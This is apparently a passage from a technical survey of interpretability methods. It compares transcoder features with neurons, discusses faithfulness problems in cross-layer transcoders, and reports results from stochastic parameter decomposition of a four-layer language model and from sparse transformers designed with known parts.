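A neuron can separate such excerpts fairly well and still respond mainly to something else, so the researchers looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. That text contained the word pair for 75.6% of the features but for almost none of the neurons. In Qwen3-4B, it contained the pair for only 2.6% of the features of a standard TopK transcoder, and for 21.7% when training also required smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the output on their own.

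Transcoder features also have more consistent meanings than neurons over their whole range of activations. In another test, a language model read ten excerpts for each of two units, then matched a further excerpt to one of them. It did about as well with neurons as with features when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. A feature's label is therefore more likely than a neuron's to fit moderate activations, which Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons mostly leave out.

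A transcoder sometimes separates meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to words that resemble "red", such as "ted". One TopK transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' down vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder direction of one of these features, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. This suggests the transcoder had combined several ambiguous neurons into a clearer unit. But the Gemma Scope feature for the same main neuron still responded to both "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the model uses these clearer units.

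### Transcoders that write to several layers

A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLPs of a model at once. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat y_l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z_{l'}$$

If several layers repeat or extend the same computation, one feature can represent it instead of a chain of similar features. This makes circuits shorter, but the substitute becomes very large. Zhuo and colleagues trained one for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 features per layer and 666 decoder matrices. Its encoders and decoders have about 94 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model.

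Middle layers are the hardest to rebuild. With ten active features in every layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was more than 40% in layers 14 to 18, compared with about 5% to 12% in the first few. Zhuo and colleagues' method instead sets a limit of 360 active features for the whole model and distributes them across layers during training. Layer 15 averaged 14.4 active features and the last layer 0.9. This lowered the average FVU slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. Doubling the number of features reduced FVU by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many features.

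Zhuo and colleagues also measured the share of the input tokens' influence on the predicted token that passes only through features, and not through the part of any MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The best version reached 61.7%. A JumpReLU version scored 58.9%, slightly higher than the 57.7% for the version with ten features per layer, even though its FVU was much higher (32.2% compared with 27.6%). The JumpReLU version had more active features, which gave the influence more paths.

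Lange and colleagues argued in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. For example, suppose the MLP of layer 10 turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and the MLP of layer 20 turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful substitute needs two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" at layer 10 and "Austin" at layer 20. This rebuilds both outputs with half as many active features, so the sparsity limit favours it. But the circuit then shows "Austin" coming directly from "Dallas". If a researcher replaced "Texas" with "California" between the two layers, the model would output "Sacramento", while the "Dallas" feature would still write "Austin".

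The last layer of Qwen3-8B-Base has an average of 0.9 active features, which fits this concern. Features from earlier layers must supply much of that MLP's rebuilt output, while the real MLP computes its output only from the vector that reaches it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two other cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features that wrote more of their output to later layers tended to resemble neurons in their own layer less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. They call this evidence preliminary. Even a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers might not resemble a neuron in any one of them.

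## Decomposing a layer's weights

A transcoder is a separate network, so it can approximate an MLP's output without computing it the same way. Parameter decomposition starts from the layer's own weight matrices. Researchers split each matrix into simple parts that add up to the original, looking for a split where only a few parts matter on any one input.

### Splitting a small matrix

The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^\top$. Given an input $x$, it computes the dot product $v^\top x$ and outputs that multiple of $u$. For example,

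$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the second part outputs zero, so the first part alone gives the correct output, (4, 2). On the input (1, −1), the first part outputs zero and the second alone gives (2, 0). If the matrix only receives multiples of these two inputs, it performs two separate operations, one at a time.

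Splitting the same matrix by columns is just as exact:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

But processing either input now requires both parts. The best split therefore depends on both the matrix's weights and the inputs it receives. A split may also have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate operations that share directions in superposition.

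These parts describe what a matrix does to a vector, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes the vectors a layer produces. Running all the parts together gives the original model, and removing some leaves a network with the same architecture. The method also works on attention matrices.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, needed as much memory for each part as for the whole model. It also required researchers to choose in advance how many parts an input should use, and it estimated their importance from gradients, which can be misleading. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method that trains rank-one parts in four steps:

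1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of parts, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$.
2. For each input, predict the importance $g_c$ of every part, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). A tiny network for each part makes this prediction from the dot product of $v_c$ with the matrix's input.
3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each part and multiply the part by $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$.
4. Run the model with these altered matrices and compare its output with the original output.

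A part with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can run at any strength from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0.6 and the random number is 0.5, the part runs at 0.8 of its strength.

Training adjusts the parts and the importance predictors together to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{weights}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{output}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{single}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

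The first term is the squared difference between the original matrices and the sums of their parts. The second measures how much the output changes when all matrices have random strengths, and the third does the same for one matrix at a time. Without the last term, the predictors could classify every part as necessary. The numbers $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ set the balance between the terms.

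Giving the unimportant parts random strengths is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the removal test. But at strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, together they add 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 to the logit, and the loss rises.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered the known mechanisms in all of their toy models, including some that the earlier method could barely handle. The toy models were small networks built for testing, not language models.

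### A whole language model with four layers

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a language model with 4 layers and 67 million parameters. Llama 3 8B is about 120 times as large, and one of its layers has more than three times as many weights as the entire smaller model. The smaller model's MLPs also have no gate.

Random strengths for the unimportant parts rarely produce the combination that changes the output most, so the researchers added an adversarial search that uses gradients to find it. Training then reduces that change. The researchers also added a penalty on parts that matter on many tokens, because some parts had combined two unrelated computations, one for positive values of $v^\top x$ and one for negative values.

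The method split 24 matrices, six in each of four layers: query, key, value, attention output, MLP up and MLP down. It could use up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000.

| Layer | Parts in use | Parts needed at an average token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The next table shows how well the parts reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss as the parts.

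| Version | Loss per token | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With only the important parts kept, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The model had already reached 5.3% after about an eighth of its training, so the discarded parts include much of what it learned later.

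The adversarial search does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore change the output completely.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance would be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. The changes cancel when all the parts are kept, but a search that keeps only the upward half adds 50 to the logit. They don't know how much resistance is enough, and they expect a better decomposition could have substantially more.

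### What single parts do

In layer 1, the query matrix has 15 parts in use and the key matrix has 48. Every attention score is then approximately a sum over at most 720 pairs:

$$q_t^\top R\,k_j \approx \sum_{c,c'} (v_c^\top \hat x_t)\,(u_c^\top R\,u_{c'})\,(v_{c'}^\top \hat x_j)$$

where $R$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. For query part 316 and key part 329, it is large for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Both parts matter at more than 96% of tokens. Removing part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, so a single head isn't the right unit for describing this behaviour.

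Query part 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and it pairs with key part 218, which responds to "it". Together they direct attention from the verb back to "it", sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The researchers also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 58.6%. One path starts in the layer 0 MLP at "princess". A value part in layer 3 reads gender information from that position, and an output part writes it at "lost". Removing that output part changes the top prediction to "his". A second path detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun.

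Six parts are enough to form these two paths. When the researchers kept only these six, the probability of "her" was 89.5%, higher than in the original model. With the other parts running at random strengths, it was 96.9%, but an adversarial choice of those strengths lowered it to less than 0.05%. A search that took such choices into account kept 150 parts, and an adversarial choice then lowered the probability only to 44.3%.

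The six parts can produce the answer, but they can't reliably suppress other parts that promote competing words. A small circuit can therefore pass a simple test and still leave out much of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in many circuit studies. The agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, passed their faithfulness test with all outside neurons fixed at their averages. But the adversarial strengths never occur when the model processes ordinary text, so a small circuit that fails the adversarial test may still help predict the model's behaviour.

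If a part's label is right, changing what the part writes should have a predictable effect. One part in the layer 2 MLP responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers replaced its output direction with the one for "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

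### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, using their parts increased the loss less than using ordinary transcoders with the same number of active units. The comparison gave the parts an advantage, because they were trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to copy each MLP separately.

Transcoders trained on the final output could raise the loss less than the parts did, but only under the conditions they were trained for. The best increased the loss by 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activations. Transcoders of this type increased it by 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations containing earlier transcoders' errors. The parts increased it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. These transcoders had apparently learned to suit a particular test setup as well as to imitate the MLPs.

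As capacity increased from half to four times the original, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently here), while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to capacity.

Parameter decomposition gave less consistent results than ordinary transcoders when the researchers repeated the training with another random seed. The average cosine similarity between a part's reading direction and its closest match in the other run was 0.52, and for writing directions it was 0.48. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81. The researchers suggest that many different splits of the same weights may be equally valid. If so, no single split gives the definitive list of a layer's operations.

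### Models built to have known parts

Researchers can check a method's results more directly if they know the right answer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model for this purpose on simple children's stories. It has 5 layers and a residual stream of 256 coordinates. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 largest activations at each token:

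$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, the output is exactly a weighted sum of at most eight known vectors. In a test that used labels to predict when neurons were active, accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the MLP of layer 2, giving each the correct number of features and active units. The transcoder left about 1% of the output unexplained, and the autoencoder left 3.8%. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned vector was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

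Even the better figure corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a substitute can reproduce an MLP almost perfectly without recovering its units. The test also suits transcoders unusually well, because this MLP has nearly the same form as a transcoder. The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed its sparsity rule, but they didn't test it on a gated MLP or include parameter decomposition in the comparison.

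They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew 80% of its associations from about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One neuron combined four unrelated roles, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". This shows how compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't show that Llama 3 8B's neurons arose that way.

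OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, are another kind of model designed to be easier to explain. According to Korznikov and colleagues, they restrict the weights instead of the activations to produce compact circuits that people can inspect. In both designs, the restriction during training shapes the units that researchers later explain. Llama 3 8B was trained without either restriction, so an explanation of a layer in one of these models doesn't necessarily apply to a layer in Llama.

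### Obstacles at the size of Llama 3 8B

Much of the computation goes into predicting which parts matter. For the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues used a separate eight-layer transformer that takes as input the inputs to all 24 matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the four-layer model has. It receives 27,648 numbers per token, and the same design would receive about 1.2 million for Llama 3 8B.

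Each new model also needs its own settings. If the penalty on importance is too high, the parts no longer reproduce the model, and if it is too low, too many are active at once. This penalty usually needs the most adjustment, along with the learning rates for the parts and for the adversarial search. Stochastic parameter decomposition was less sensitive to its settings than its predecessor, but adding the adversarial search introduced more settings to tune.

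The remaining work is to label the parts and explain how they interact. A language model wrote a short label for each of 10,000 parts from up to 30 excerpts, although it missed, for example, that two query parts respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text. Explaining the interactions is harder because the MLP's activation function acts on neurons, and several parts can contribute to the same neuron. The traced paths show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but they don't give the function that combines them.
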